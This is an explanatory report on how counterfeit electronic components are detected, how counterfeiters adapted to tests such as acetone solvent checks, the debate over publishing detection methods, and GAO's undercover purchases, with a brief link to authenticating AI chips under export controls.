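# How Counterfeiters Adapted to Inspection of Electronic Components, and What It Predicts for AI Chip Authentication

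## What inspectors look for in an electronic component

A counterfeit electronic component is a part sold as something it is not, such as a used chip sold as new, an ordinary grade sold as military grade, or a copy sold as the original company's product. Buyers inspect parts to catch counterfeits, counterfeiters change whatever inspectors have learned to look for, and inspectors add another test. Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, dates the start of this work at the University of Maryland to about 2006, when a laboratory there began to find counterfeit parts and realized it might have overlooked them before.

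Most of these parts are integrated circuits, or chips. The circuit is on a die, a piece of silicon often smaller than a fingernail. Because the die is fragile, the manufacturer encloses it in a plastic or ceramic body called a package. Inside many packages, fine bond wires connect the die to metal leads, which a factory later solders to a circuit board. Other packages have solder balls underneath instead of leads. A buyer looking at the part sees only the package and its markings, which normally give the manufacturer's name or logo, the part number, the grade, a lot code for the production batch and a date code for the time of manufacture. These markings are printed in ink or made by laser on the surface, so a forger can replace them.

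The simplest protection is to buy only from the original manufacturer (the company that designed the part and sells it under its own name) or from distributors it has authorized by contract. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, a 2014 survey by Guin, Huang and colleagues, cites this advice from the US Semiconductor Industry Association and adds that authorized distributors have run into counterfeits too. The larger problem is that authorized sources often no longer have the part. A chip may go out of production within a year or two, while a military aircraft flies for decades and needs spare parts the whole time. Its owner then turns to a broker, who buys and resells parts on the open market without a contract with the original manufacturer. A part can pass through half a dozen intermediaries before it reaches the buyer, according to *The Hidden Dangers of Chop-Shop Electronics*, a 2013 article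 in IEEE Spectrum.

Counterfeiters imitate parts still in production as well as discontinued ones. ERAI, a private US organization, collects reports of suspect parts from the industry. Of the parts reported to it in 2025, 60% were obsolete and 36% were still in production (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*). *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* (Wagner, 2019) says that the vast majority of counterfeits in US defense supplies imitate parts still in production, but it gives no count, so ERAI's figures deserve more weight.

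### Seven kinds of counterfeit

Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, distinguish seven kinds and trace where each can enter the supply chain.

| Kind | What the buyer receives | Main points of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part from a discarded circuit board, sold as new | Electronic scrap |
| Relabeled | A part with false markings, such as a higher grade or a uniform lot code | Packaging plants, resellers, scrap |
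| Cloned | A newly made copy, based on reverse engineering or a stolen design | Design and chip fabrication |
| Overproduced | A part that a contract factory made beyond its order and sold on its own account | Chip fabrication and packaging |
| Defective or out of specification | A part that failed the manufacturer's tests and should have gone to scrap | Chip fabrication and packaging |
| Falsely documented | A part with forged certificates, or with genuine ones from another lot | Resellers |
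| Tampered | A part with a hidden change that can disable it or leak data | Any stage |

The categories overlap. A recycled part often needs a new date code to pass as new, and false papers can accompany any other type of counterfeit.

SMT Corp., a Connecticut company that examines suspect parts, estimated in 2010 that recycled parts made up 80 to 90% of the counterfeits in circulation. Guin and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate in their 2014 survey, attributing more than 80% of incidents to recycled and relabeled parts combined. Both figures can be based only on detected counterfeits. A scratched chip from a scrap heap is fairly easy to detect and an overproduced one is very hard, so the true share of recycled parts may well be lower.

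Still, most of what inspectors know concerns recycling, and its traces shaped their tests. Recyclers heat old boards, sometimes to 400 °C, until the solder melts and the parts come loose. Heat, impacts and washing can crack a package, bend its leads or separate the die from the material around it. If the old markings are wrong for the sale, counterfeiters sand them off and cover the sanding marks with a new black coat. This practice, known as blacktopping, can also leave evidence.

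### From the cheapest test to the costliest

Inspection starts with the paperwork and packaging because checking them costs almost nothing. The inspector compares the shipping labels and lot codes with the certificate of conformance, the seller's signed statement that the parts are what the order specifies. Several date codes within one supposed lot or a missing antistatic bag are warning signs. In August 2011, Boeing warned the US Navy about a used programmable chip, sold as new, in the ice-detection module of a P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft. The module had failed on a test flight. According to IEEE Spectrum, parts with the same lot code had four different date codes and differently shaped ceramic packages, and some pins were shorter than the data sheet specified. BAE Systems, which supplied the module, had acquired about 300 suspect chips, many of them untested.

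Noticing those discrepancies did not require a laboratory. But consistent paperwork is only weak evidence that a component is authentic, because a seller can copy a genuine certificate and ship it with another lot. For an old design, the manufacturer may no longer have the records to check the certificate against.

Inspectors next examine the part under a microscope, starting at a magnification below ten. Fresh solder on the leads of a "new" part suggests that it has already been mounted on a board. A ghost marking, the faint remainder of older text under the present text, suggests relabeling. Guin and colleagues show an Intel chip whose package still had the imprint of a heat sink, the metal block that cools a chip in use. Das describes a counterfeit Motorola microcontroller that lacked the country of origin marked on the authentic part. Trace's *Counterfeit Electronic Components*, an undated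 guide from a test laboratory, reports that about three quarters of the counterfeits that fail inspection fail at this visual stage. The method depends on careless work by the forger, though, so it can't detect a counterfeit with a clean surface and the right text.

Inspectors wipe the package with acetone or a stronger solvent to check whether its surface has been recoated. Genuine markings should stay in place. A paint-like false coat dissolves and exposes the sanding beneath, though some newer coatings resist the solvent.

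Inspectors first look inside a part with X-ray imaging, which leaves it intact. The image shows whether the package contains a die, how large the die is and how the bond wires run, but the die's outline does not identify the circuit on it. *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (Tehranipoor, 2018) examined five samples of one part that looked the same from outside apart from scratches. X-rays showed that the third had a different die and different wiring, and a three-dimensional scan showed that it lacked one connection, probably the ground wire. Inspectors ideally compare each part with a reference part of known origin. Without one, they can only compare the parts in a lot with each other, which finds the odd one out but fails if the whole lot is counterfeit in the same way.

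For acoustic imaging, the inspector immerses the part in water or alcohol and sends ultrasound through it. Air reflects sound very differently from plastic or silicon, so cracks, voids and gaps between the die and package stand out. The method can also pick up sanding marks and ghost markings on the surface. It detects damage well but reveals little about the cause, since a genuine part that its owner stored or handled badly may have the same cracks as a counterfeit.

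The finish on the leads raises a similar problem. Inspectors can identify the elements in a metal coating with X-ray fluorescence, because each element emits a characteristic spectrum when bombarded with X-rays. In one comparison by Guin and colleagues, a part pulled from an old board had a thicker coating than the known good samples, and the coating contained some of the metal lead. That strongly suggests earlier use, but a part can also be recoated for legitimate reasons. An article in the trade publication I-Connect007 describes suspect parts whose defects were not enough to reject them, because pre-tinning could have produced the same defects. The customer's program required this fresh coat of solder for parts stored longer than three years. The analysts had to look for subtler differences between the suspect parts and authentic ones.

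Electrical tests check whether the part works. The simplest, a curve trace, records how the current at a pin changes with the voltage. The most thorough tests all the chip's functions over its whole temperature range, and for a complex chip this is among the most expensive tests. Electrical tests catch empty packages and wrong dies, and sometimes ordinary parts marked as a better grade. One suspect part in the 2014 survey failed at −35 °C although it was rated for colder temperatures.

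A used chip, however, usually works. Of the suspect counterfeits in ERAI's reports for 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. If the rest had no electrical result, two-thirds of the parts with a result passed. Akhoundov points out that companies often leave successful tests out of their reports, so the real number of passes is probably higher. But the failures are also undercounted, because ERAI classes a part as nonconforming, not suspect counterfeit, when a failed electrical test is the only evidence against it. Whichever bias is larger, a buyer who relied on electrical tests alone would accept many counterfeits.

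Researchers have tried to measure wear itself. Transistors slow down with use, and in a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, a signal path in a chip slowed by about 10% after one year and 17% after four. In a separate experiment, researchers took 49 measurements on each of 313 microprocessors, before and during artificial aging. A classifier trained only on new chips then separated new from aged ones without an error. These results are encouraging, but they came from favorable conditions. Both methods need a stock of chips known to be new, to establish how much new chips vary, and buyers of discontinued parts seldom have one.

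Decapsulation comes last because it destroys the part. An analyst dissolves the plastic with acid, or lifts the lid off a ceramic package, and photographs the die at a magnification of 500 or more. Dies often carry the manufacturer's logo, a part number and a design year. Wagner shows a part marked as an Analog Devices amplifier that contains a different manufacturer's die with a different function. A cheaper functional test would also have caught this part. Decapsulation gives the most direct evidence of what the silicon is, but much less evidence of its history. The die in a recycled part has the correct markings because the original manufacturer made it. The same is true of an overproduced part, which Wagner notes looks genuine even under X-ray. If an overproduced part fails in service, engineers may mistake the failure for a random one in a genuine part.

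### Standards and samples

SAE International, which writes engineering standards, has codified most of this practice. Its standard AS5553 applies to companies that use electronic parts in their products, AS6081 to brokers and other independent distributors, and AS6171 to test laboratories. In April 2026 Das listed the current revisions as AS5553E, from 2025, and AS6081A, from 2023. AS6171 dated from 2018 and was undergoing a full-scale update, which adds new test methods and extends the standard to tampered parts. By June there was already a course on the update's consequences, which the University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) mentions.

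AS6171 ties the amount of testing to the risk. In the version Tehranipoor presents, a part for a very low-risk use gets a visual inspection, a check for relabeling, a lead-finish analysis and a curve trace. The next level adds X-ray, acoustic imaging and decapsulation. Only parts for the most critical uses undergo burn-in, in which the laboratory runs them under stress for days to bring out early failures.

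Inspectors test fewer parts as the tests get more expensive. They look over the entire lot and examine a sample of 119 parts in detail. Three of these then undergo solvent tests, lead-finish analysis and finally decapsulation. In a lot of several thousand chips, the most direct evidence may therefore come from three, and it applies to the rest only if the lot is uniform.

Samples are small because testing is expensive and slow. Trace quotes $1,500 to $2,000 for full screening of an average lot, and Tehranipoor puts test time at several hours per part. In the same slides, Tehranipoor criticizes the standards as they stood in 2018 for covering only recycled and relabeled parts, and says that no method short of destroying a chip could identify a counterfeit with complete confidence.

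### How many counterfeits turn up

The best-known figures come from an inquiry by the US Senate Committee on Armed Services, which in 2011 collected data on about 1,800 cases from 2009 and 2010 involving more than a million suspect parts. The committee looked closely at about 100 cases and found suspect parts in the supply chains for the C-17 transport aircraft, the CH-46 helicopter and an Army missile defense system. An earlier US Department of Commerce study, which Wagner cites, counted roughly 3,300 incidents in the military supply chain in 2005 and more than 8,000 in 2008.

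All such numbers measure detection as well as fraud. Military contractors test more than commercial firms do, and so they find more.

The newest annual count, from ERAI, is 748 reported parts in 2025. About 69% were suspect counterfeits, and the rest had other faults. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* gave 1,055 for the year before, the highest total since 2015, so the count fell 29%. But the 2024 figure included a single batch of 248 parts from the US government, mostly or entirely fan assemblies. Without that batch, the decline is about 7%.

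World chip sales meanwhile grew by about 26%, and in earlier years reports had tended to rise with sales. Akhoundov suggests as one explanation that AI-related components drove about 35% of the growth and are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated. That is plausible, but undetected forgeries would also be missing from the reports. Original manufacturers, who know their own products best, supplied only 4% of the reports.

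The count for 2025 also stops too early to capture the full effect of the memory shortage. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how AI data centers' demand for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip's package, has left other buyers short. In *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026), the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects the worst to last through mid-2027. Shortages push buyers toward brokers, so a rise in counterfeits would not be surprising.

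There are signs of one. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers are selling fake DDR5 with empty plastic chips* describes a buyer in Japan who cut open the chips on a laptop memory module in May 2026 and found plain plastic, along with other reports from Asian markets. By September, small makers of phones and laptops were testing their incoming memory for fakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. One of them, the Finnish phone company Jolla, stress-tests every batch to check that the chips are new, not salvaged from old devices, according to the Chinese-language report 快科技's *没有配额就出局！内存荒持续至2027年* (2026). These are individual cases and precautions. There is no annual figure for 2026 yet because ERAI's totals cover calendar years. In 2025, reports of counterfeit or faulty memory chips dipped slightly.

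### AI chips and export controls

Export controls give inspectors a different reason to check AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most capable ones to China, arguing that large numbers of them would strengthen China's military, and it has revised the limits several times. Das counts export controls among the forces that reshaped the unofficial market for parts in 2024 and 2025. An export license covers a particular product, buyer and destination, but the chips are small and expensive, and a buyer can later resell them or move them across a border. An official who visits a data center could therefore use proof that the chips in the racks are the ones the exporter shipped there. Governments that agreed to limit AI computing would need similar proof to count each other's chips. The holder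 of a restricted AI chip may want the inspection to fail, unlike the holder of an ordinary counterfeit part, who is usually the victim of the fraud and wants the inspector to find it.

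## Coatings that survived the solvent test

Until 2009, an inspector could expose most blacktopped parts with a cotton swab and acetone, or even a milder mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol. In July 2009, SMT Corp. found a coating that neither liquid affected. Where the forger had applied it carefully, it looked almost identical to a factory surface. An inspector who followed the usual procedure would have accepted the part as genuine.

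Thomas Sharpe, vice president of SMT, and Lawrence Kessler, president of the acoustic imaging company Sonoscan, wrote the main account of the discovery, *New Techniques to ID Counterfeit ICs*, for Circuits Assembly in 2010. SMT is a distributor that buys discontinued parts on the open market, tests them and sells them to defense and aerospace companies. It had good reason to inspect its suppliers' parts closely, but it also had a commercial interest in being known for finding counterfeits that others missed.

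SMT suspected that the coating was a heat-curing epoxy containing dust ground off real packages, which would explain the good match in color and texture. An elemental analysis gave this idea some support, since the coating's composition was similar to that of genuine surfaces, though not identical.

### Six months to a usable test

Honeywell Aerospace shared the first solution in September 2009, a process that stripped the new coating with a heated solvent called Uresolve. But the solvent could also strip the topcoat that manufacturers put on most parts, so inspectors could no longer conclude that a forger had applied any layer that came off. They had to look for sanding marks underneath, because there are none under a factory topcoat.

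SMT then looked for conditions that would remove the false coat and spare the factory one. SMT Corporation's *Dynasolve 750 Testing* (2010) describes soaking similar genuine and counterfeit parts in Dynasolve 750, an industrial solvent for cured plastics, at temperatures from 80 to 180 °C in five-degree steps, for up to an hour at each. By January 2010 the company had settled on 45 minutes at 105 °C, which consistently removed the false coat and left the factory topcoats in place. At 140 °C the same soak damaged a part known to be good. SMT immersed only half of each part, so the treated and untreated surfaces lay side by side.

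But the soak also damaged the inside of the part. Acoustic images from before and after showed new gaps between the plastic and the leads, in genuine and counterfeit parts alike, and SMT classed the test as destructive. *Novel Approaches for the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components*, written for In Compliance by two engineers at the test laboratory Trace, explains that how harsh a test is determines whether an inspector can use it on a whole lot or only on a sample. An inspector can swab every part with acetone, but can soak only as many as the buyer is willing to lose. The new coating could therefore still go undetected on parts that weren't soaked, even after SMT had found a way to detect it.

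Inspectors can scrape the surface with a razor blade, which is quicker than a hot bath. Hammond recommends this in *Acetone to test for blacktopping doesn't always work in counterfeit detection* because many coatings are now baked on and resist acetone. Hammond formerly chaired the group behind AS6081, the standard for independent distributors. The Trace engineers also recommend a blade and say it will not remove the surface of a good component. Kessler and Sharpe disagree, saying that factory topcoats scrape off too. If they are right, a layer that scrapes off does not by itself prove that a component is counterfeit, and the inspector again needs to find sanding marks. Hammond acknowledges that scraping results are sometimes hard to interpret.

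### Signs elsewhere on the part

The new coat hid the sanding marks, but the parts had other faults. Many packages have a small molded cavity that marks pin one, the pin from which engineers count the rest. On a genuine part, the cavity's floor is flat and smooth. On some of SMT's counterfeits the spray had roughened the cavity, and on some it had coated the upper edge of the package's sides. A rough cavity is therefore evidence that a part is counterfeit. Other counterfeits had clean cavities, so a smooth one is only weak evidence that a part is genuine.

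The leads were suspicious because they looked too good. A manufacturer plates the leads while they are straight and bends them afterwards, which cracks the plating at the bend. It also cuts them to length, so bare copper shows at the ends. A counterfeiter who replates a used part has to plate leads that are already bent and cut, so the new plating has no cracks, rounds off the ends and covers the copper.

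Sonoscan added a comparison between the top and bottom of the same package. Inspectors using acoustic imaging customarily scan the top and had found little use for scans of the bottom. On a genuine part, the two surfaces look the same in an ultrasound image because the manufacturer formed them from one material in one molding step. On a blacktopped part, they often look very different. The comparison needs no reference part, which helps with discontinued chips.

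An older acoustic test was becoming less useful by then. It measures the acoustic impedance of the package, which is the speed of sound in the material multiplied by its density. If genuine parts measure about 4.3 megarayls and a new delivery measures 7.6, the delivery may be counterfeit, or the manufacturer may have changed its plastic. Kessler and Sharpe reported in 2010 that some makers of complete copies were already choosing plastics to match the impedance of genuine parts, but did not say how many did this or how well it worked.

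A coating does not repair damage inside the part. For certain kinds of package, one industry standard allows gaps across at most half of the layer that attaches the die. Sonoscan measured gaps across 57% of that layer in a known counterfeit. A single bad part proves little, so Sonoscan also looked for patterns across groups of parts. In one set of genuine parts, all the gaps were small and at the same corner, while in the matching counterfeits they varied in size and location, and some reached the face of the die. Parts taken from many different boards would be expected to vary in this way.

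Washing also leaves evidence. In *Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the U.S. Military Supply Chain* (2011), his written testimony for the Senate inquiry, Sharpe described a visit in July 2008 to the Chinese city of Shantou, where workers washed used chips in a river and dried them on the bank. Manufacturers rinse parts only in deionized water, which has had its dissolved salts removed. According to the Trace engineers, ion chromatography, which separates and measures such salts, can show that a part has been in contact with tap water.

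They also propose electron microscopy at several thousand times magnification, and say that a false coat cannot match the exact texture of the original surface. They give no figures for this, and their laboratory sells such examinations. However, SMT Corporation (2011) evidently found the method useful, since its slides for the same Senate hearing showed suspect surfaces beside genuine ones at 5,000 times magnification.

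Nearly all these methods, as the Trace engineers point out, need an authentic part for comparison. Solvent and a swab had required much less.

### The time between moves

In his testimony, Sharpe listed three processes that he believed counterfeiters had designed to evade the inspections then in use. One was the coating that resisted acetone, which SMT had made public in August 2009, a month after finding it. In June 2011 the company reported the second, a way of removing a manufacturer's markings without having to recoat the part. In November 2011, the month of the hearing, it reported the third, which removed and reconditioned the top surface of ceramic parts.

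The solvent tests could not detect the process from June 2011, because acetone and Dynasolve expose a false coat by dissolving it and this process left no coat. SMT's temperature and soaking time could not help, however well they worked on coated parts. Sharpe described each process in a single line and did not name the test that had exposed it.

| Date | Move | Months since the previous move |
|---|---|---|
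| July 2009 | SMT finds a coating that acetone does not remove | – |
| September 2009 | Honeywell shares a heated solvent that removes it | 2 |
| January 2010 | SMT finds conditions that spare factory topcoats | 4 |
| June 2011 | SMT reports removal of markings without recoating | 17 |
| November 2011 | SMT reports reconditioned ceramic surfaces | 5 |

Inspectors thus needed two months for a first answer to the coating and six for one they could rely on. Every date in the table is one on which an inspector found or announced something, and nobody recorded when the forgers began, so we can't conclude that the forgers then took 17 months to respond. The coating may have been on the market long before July 2009, and every part that carried it would have passed the acetone test in the meantime. The process without recoating may even be older than SMT's refined test, in which case the forgers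 didn't develop it in response to that test.

It is also uncertain whether the same people made these moves. Ceramic packages are a different product from plastic ones, and a workshop that learned to recondition them may have had nothing to do with the epoxy coating. Sharpe told the senators that counterfeiters were "most certainly" monitoring what inspectors could detect. The coating's resistance to acetone fits that claim well, but Sharpe cited no document or witness from the forgers' side. A coating that cures hard might also resist acetone just because its maker wanted it to be durable.

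### What NASA found on genuine parts

A stronger solvent is useful only if it does not affect genuine parts. Kessler and Sharpe wrote that the refined process had no effect on the factory topcoat of any authentic component SMT tested. They described the range of parts as wide but did not say how many were tested.

NASA ran its own check three years later. Shacka (2013), in *Evaluation of Solvent Resistance Tests*, tested nine types of part that NASA believed to be authentic and had kept in its custody since receiving them. Five were microcircuits (four in plastic packages and one in ceramic), and the others were a capacitor, a resistor, a transformer and a transistor. Their date codes ran from 1988 to 2003. Shacka exposed one part of each type to each of four solvents, 36 parts in all, and examined them for changes to the markings and the package.

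Neither acetone nor the mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol affected any of the nine. A third solvent, 1-methyl-2-pyrrolidinone at about 115 to 120 °C, fractured the resistor's package, but that resistor had stayed in the hot liquid roughly five minutes longer than the procedure allows. Shacka repeated the test on two more resistors for the correct time, and both survived. Another, which Shacka deliberately heated for longer, fractured in the same way. Leaving a genuine part in this solvent a few minutes too long can therefore cause damage that looks like a counterfeit's defect.

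Dynasolve 750, used at SMT's temperature and for SMT's 45 minutes, altered the packages of seven of the nine part types, including all four plastic microcircuits. The capacitor and the transistor did not change. On six types, material came off when Shacka wiped the part with a swab. The resistor partly dissolved.

These results are hard to reconcile with SMT's. Differences in method might explain part of the gap. Shacka immersed the whole part, whereas SMT immersed half. Shacka also noted that hot plates heat unevenly. SMT had seen damage at 140 °C but did not report the temperature at which damage begins, so it is unclear how much a hot spot would matter. Plastics also vary between manufacturers and decades, and SMT did not give the ages of its samples. NASA tested only one part of each type, so its results cannot show whether a second part from the same lot would have reacted the same way.

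The most important difference may be what counts as a failed test. NASA's procedure had the tester record any permanent change in the surface's color or texture. SMT looked for sanding marks under the layer that came off. A genuine part that loses some of its surface fails by NASA's criterion but could pass by SMT's. Shacka warned of probable false positives only for the resistor's molding compound, although the results show package damage in seven types.

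Suppose a laboratory tests 100 lots of different part types, of which 10 are counterfeit, and treats any change in the surface as an alarm. If the solvent exposes all 10 and also alters seven in nine of the genuine lots, the laboratory gets 80 alarms, 70 of them false. If SMT's result held for every type, there would be 10 alarms, all correct. NASA's nine types were not a representative sample, so the true number of false alarms could lie almost anywhere between zero and 70. An inspector who soaks a suspect part without an authentic one beside it cannot tell whether the solvent also alters genuine parts of that type.

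A false alarm is expensive because the buyer must either reject genuine parts that may be out of production or pay for decapsulation, which destroys more of them. The soak itself uses up a few parts whatever the result. NASA tested no counterfeits, so its trial doesn't show how many the solvent would catch. SMT tested both genuine and counterfeit parts but published no counts. Neither measured both how often the test flags genuine parts and how often it misses counterfeits.

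### Whether to publish the tests

NASA could repeat SMT's procedure because the temperature and soaking time were public, but counterfeiters could read them too. McHale (2015), in *Threat of counterfeit parts to defense supply chain getting worse*, interviewed Sharpe and three other people from the parts trade. Sharpe said that whenever someone publicized a new detection method, counterfeiters learned what had given them away and improved on it "seemingly overnight". By then he wanted the public sharing of methods to end, and he recommended closely guarded technologies instead, such as Barricade, a system that the research organization Battelle had developed over the previous three years.

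Sharpe's example was AS6171, the standard for test laboratories. In his Senate testimony four years earlier, he had listed it among the signs of steady progress. Now he said that clones had "already" defeated it, because it was designed to detect altered genuine parts. SMT had first found highly advanced clones in 2012. SAE International did not release the standard, *Test Methods Standard* (2016), until October 30, 2016, some 15 months after the interview.

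The example does not fit the argument very well. If clones could defeat AS6171 before it was published, its publication cannot have taught their makers how. Many of its methods were already public, but a clone passes the solvent test simply because its surface is new, with no old markings to remove and nothing to cover up. It would pass even if its maker did not know that inspectors used acetone. The 2009 coating is better evidence for Sharpe's view, since acetone was the standard test and the new material withstood it.

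Forgers can also learn about tests from rejected sales. The Trace engineers report that companies that detect counterfeits typically refuse to pay for them and throw them away. An unpaid seller knows the parts failed somehow, and can probably find out why by asking, or by changing one thing and trying again. Keeping a test method unpublished would slow such a seller down, though perhaps not by much.

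Sharpe also had a commercial interest in secrecy. SMT had invested heavily in equipment and engineers to find clones, and secrecy would protect that investment from competitors as well as counterfeiters. In 2011 he had told the Senate that defense contractors were cutting their lists of approved open-market suppliers to three or four closely audited companies, and that most open-market suppliers could not detect many counterfeiting techniques in-house. Keeping detection technologies secret would leave those suppliers further behind and their customers more exposed to counterfeits.

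Much of the case for open standards is that people outside the laboratory can interpret and check its work. Heinichen, in *SAE AS6171 (Test Methods Standard)*, gives the purpose as uniform requirements and consistent test techniques throughout a global supply chain. A buyer in one country can then order a test from a laboratory in another and know what the result means. ERAI's *SAE Releases "A" Revision to AS6171 Slash Sheet 2* reports that the revision adds minimum training and certification for the people who do the testing. SAE International notes that test data on anomalies can help a court decide whether there was fraud or negligence, but a court can hardly weigh a result if nobody is allowed to explain how the laboratory got it. The NASA trial also shows that outsiders can find faults in a method when they know its details.

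The other panelists did not discuss secrecy. Lee Mathiesen of Lansdale Semiconductor agreed that better detection leads to better counterfeits, but he concluded that buyers should use authorized sources, because nondestructive testing can't catch everything and destructive testing of every part would leave none to use. Lansdale is an authorized supplier, so it stood to benefit from this advice. Sharpe also called authorized suppliers the best answer. Buying from them is not an option, however, when none can deliver the part a buyer needs.

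Inspectors have options between publishing everything and keeping their methods secret. The Trace engineers published their methods but object to fixed lists of tests in purchase orders, because counterfeiters can learn from a list what to evade. They recommend varying the tests, so that a forger who knows every test still does not know which ones a particular lot will face. Inspectors can also share methods with each other, as with Honeywell's solvent, which gave SMT a starting point for a better test within four months. In 2011 Sharpe asked for a federally funded repository where companies could send suspect parts for a final decision, which would pool the evidence without publishing the methods.

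Later cases partly support Sharpe on clones. Akhoundov, in *How to Spot a Counterfeit*, describes 50 parts marked as an Analog Devices amplifier. They had the right dimensions and no scratches or remnants of solder. The leads had bare metal at the cut ends and stress marks at the bends, the same signs that had distinguished genuine leads in 2010. Solvents and scraping revealed no resurfacing, and X-rays of five parts showed a consistent interior. The laboratory then opened one part and found a die that had an unknown logo and did not match a known good sample. The other 49 all failed an electrical test because their output voltage was too low.

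The surface tests failed to detect this lot, as Sharpe had predicted for clones in general. Decapsulation and electrical testing, both included in AS6171, did expose it. The claim that clones had defeated the standard was therefore too strong, at least for counterfeits of this quality. Sharpe was concerned with better clones, which also come close to the original electrically. Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics told McHale that clones tend to work at room temperature and fail in extreme heat or cold. A laboratory that could afford a full temperature test could still catch such clones with a published method.

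Publication weakens solvent tests more than die inspection. A forger who learns that buyers use acetone needs only a different coating, but one who learns that buyers open the package and look at the die needs the right silicon, which is far more expensive to make or obtain. In 2015 Mathiesen wondered who could afford to reverse-engineer and manufacture clones at a competitive price, and suggested a state, without offering evidence. Secrecy probably matters most for tests that are cheap to evade, which are also the ones ordinary buyers can afford to run.

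The old tests still catch some counterfeits. In the ERAI report on 2025, Akhoundov writes that additional checks, including visual inspection and solvent tests, might confirm that parts with a failed electrical test are suspect. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80% of that year's reports. Crude counterfeits have evidently persisted even though better ones exist. Sharpe expected this in 2015, when he said that traditional counterfeits would continue as long as someone bought them.

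SMT has continued to share some of what it knows. *Symposium on Counterfeit Parts and Materials* (Sharpe, 2017) announces a talk at a University of Maryland symposium about how much the markings on clones had improved and how the layers of clones differ in cross-section from those of authentic parts. SMT was on the program again in 2026, with a talk on advanced detection techniques. Das notes that only participants and members of the university's consortium can get the full presentations. This keeps the details off the open internet, but a forger could presumably pay to attend.

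Open standards also change slowly, a disadvantage Sharpe did not mention in 2015. SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) contains separate methods for false markings, for resurfacing and for surface texture under an electron microscope. SMT had shown the Senate such textures in 2011, five years before the first edition. SAE dates the revision to May 2017, while ERAI reported its publication in April 2018. In April 2026, according to Das, the next revision was still waiting for the rest of the AS6171 update. The revised method for acoustic imaging was also waiting, although it had passed its ballot in December 2020.

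## Parts relabeled to order and mixed into genuine lots

Counterfeiters sand and recoat a chip so they can print more valuable markings on it. The new markings can show a different maker, part number or country of origin, a later date, a faster speed or a wider temperature range. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, includes a magazine's account of a dealer in Guiyu, a recycling center near Shantou. His workers sanded used commercial chips and relabeled them as military. The dealer said all the dates were also false, because the chips came from computer boards of the 1980s and 1990s and customers wanted parts made after 2000.

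Many relabeled parts work when the buyer tests them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner and Employee of Florida-based Company Indicted* (2010), military-grade chips cost more because their makers use special manufacturing techniques and test them in extreme heat, cold and vibration. An ordinary version of the same chip may behave identically at room temperature, so a buyer has to repeat the hot and cold tests to notice the difference. A false part number is riskier for the forger, but several companies may make similar amplifiers or memory chips, and a quick check that an amplifier amplifies will not distinguish between them. Electrical tests will not reveal a false date unless earlier use has noticeably worn the chip.

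One case at the hearing suggests that many such parts work. L-3 Display Systems, which makes cockpit displays for military aircraft, noticed in November 2010 that the failure rate of one memory chip had risen from 8.5% to 27%. A laboratory found that the chips had been blacktopped and judged them suspect counterfeits. Even at the higher rate, nearly three in four did not fail, and L-3 had already put chips from the suspect lot into more than 500 displays. An engineer at another L-3 division told the committee that its system tests would show whether a part worked. That may well be right, but the chipmaker Xilinx warned that a different batch of used chips might work at first and that nobody could predict how much longer they would last.

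### Orders for parts that could not exist

The best evidence that sellers label parts to match what buyers request comes from undercover purchases by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. According to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), its investigators invented a company in 2011, with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. The company applied to three online platforms where vendors offer hard-to-find military parts. Two admitted it, one without receiving all the documents it had requested. None of the three contacted the company's references.

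The investigators then placed 16 orders of three kinds, always asking for new parts in their original packaging:

- Seven orders were for real but rare or obsolete parts.
- Five were for real part numbers with date codes later than the last date of manufacture.
- Four were for part numbers that did not exist. The Senate committee had made them up by changing the portion of a real number that specifies performance.

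Of the 396 vendors that offered parts, 334 were in China, 25 in the United States and 37 elsewhere. For each order, GAO chose the first of the lowest-priced vendors to provide enough information to complete a purchase. As a result, all 16 orders went to vendors in China, 13 in total, and all 16 deliveries were fake.

SMT Corp., the company that had found the acetone-resistant coating, examined the 12 deliveries with real part numbers. It classified them all as suspect counterfeit, the strongest term an independent laboratory may use.

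| Test | Deliveries tested | Deliveries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscopy of the surface | 12 | 10 |
| Opening the package and examining the die | 12 | 9 |
| Elements in the lead finish (X-ray fluorescence) | 12 | 6 |
| Ordinary solvents and scraping | 6 | 4 |
| Dynasolve | 4 | 3 |
| X-ray imaging | 12 | 3 |
| Package dimensions | 12 | 1 |
| Solderability | 12 | 1 |

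Some of the false labels were crude. Dynasolve exposed the remains of a different maker's name and part number under the surface of one signal-switching chip. Two memory chips from another delivery contained a competitor's dies, one with a copyright date of 1986 and the other 1992. In six deliveries, the finish on the pins contained no lead, although military specifications require at least 3%.

The three deliveries that passed the die examination were all of the same memory chip. In one of them, the dies were consistent with the authentic part, but the package bore a date code from 2007 and the manufacturer had last shipped the chip in 2003. Opening the package could not expose this fraud because only the date was false. Production records and surface tests exposed it.

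The orders with impossible dates are the most convincing part of the experiment because their outcome does not depend on SMT's judgment. No genuine part could have met the request, so an honest vendor had to decline or point out the mistake. For example, GAO asked for an amplifier made in 2005 or later. The vendor promised one made in 2010 or later, although the amplifier's maker had announced the last chance to buy it in 2001. In GAO's interim testimony, *DOD Supply Chain*, Hillman (2011) put the gap between the part's last production and its claimed date at nine years.

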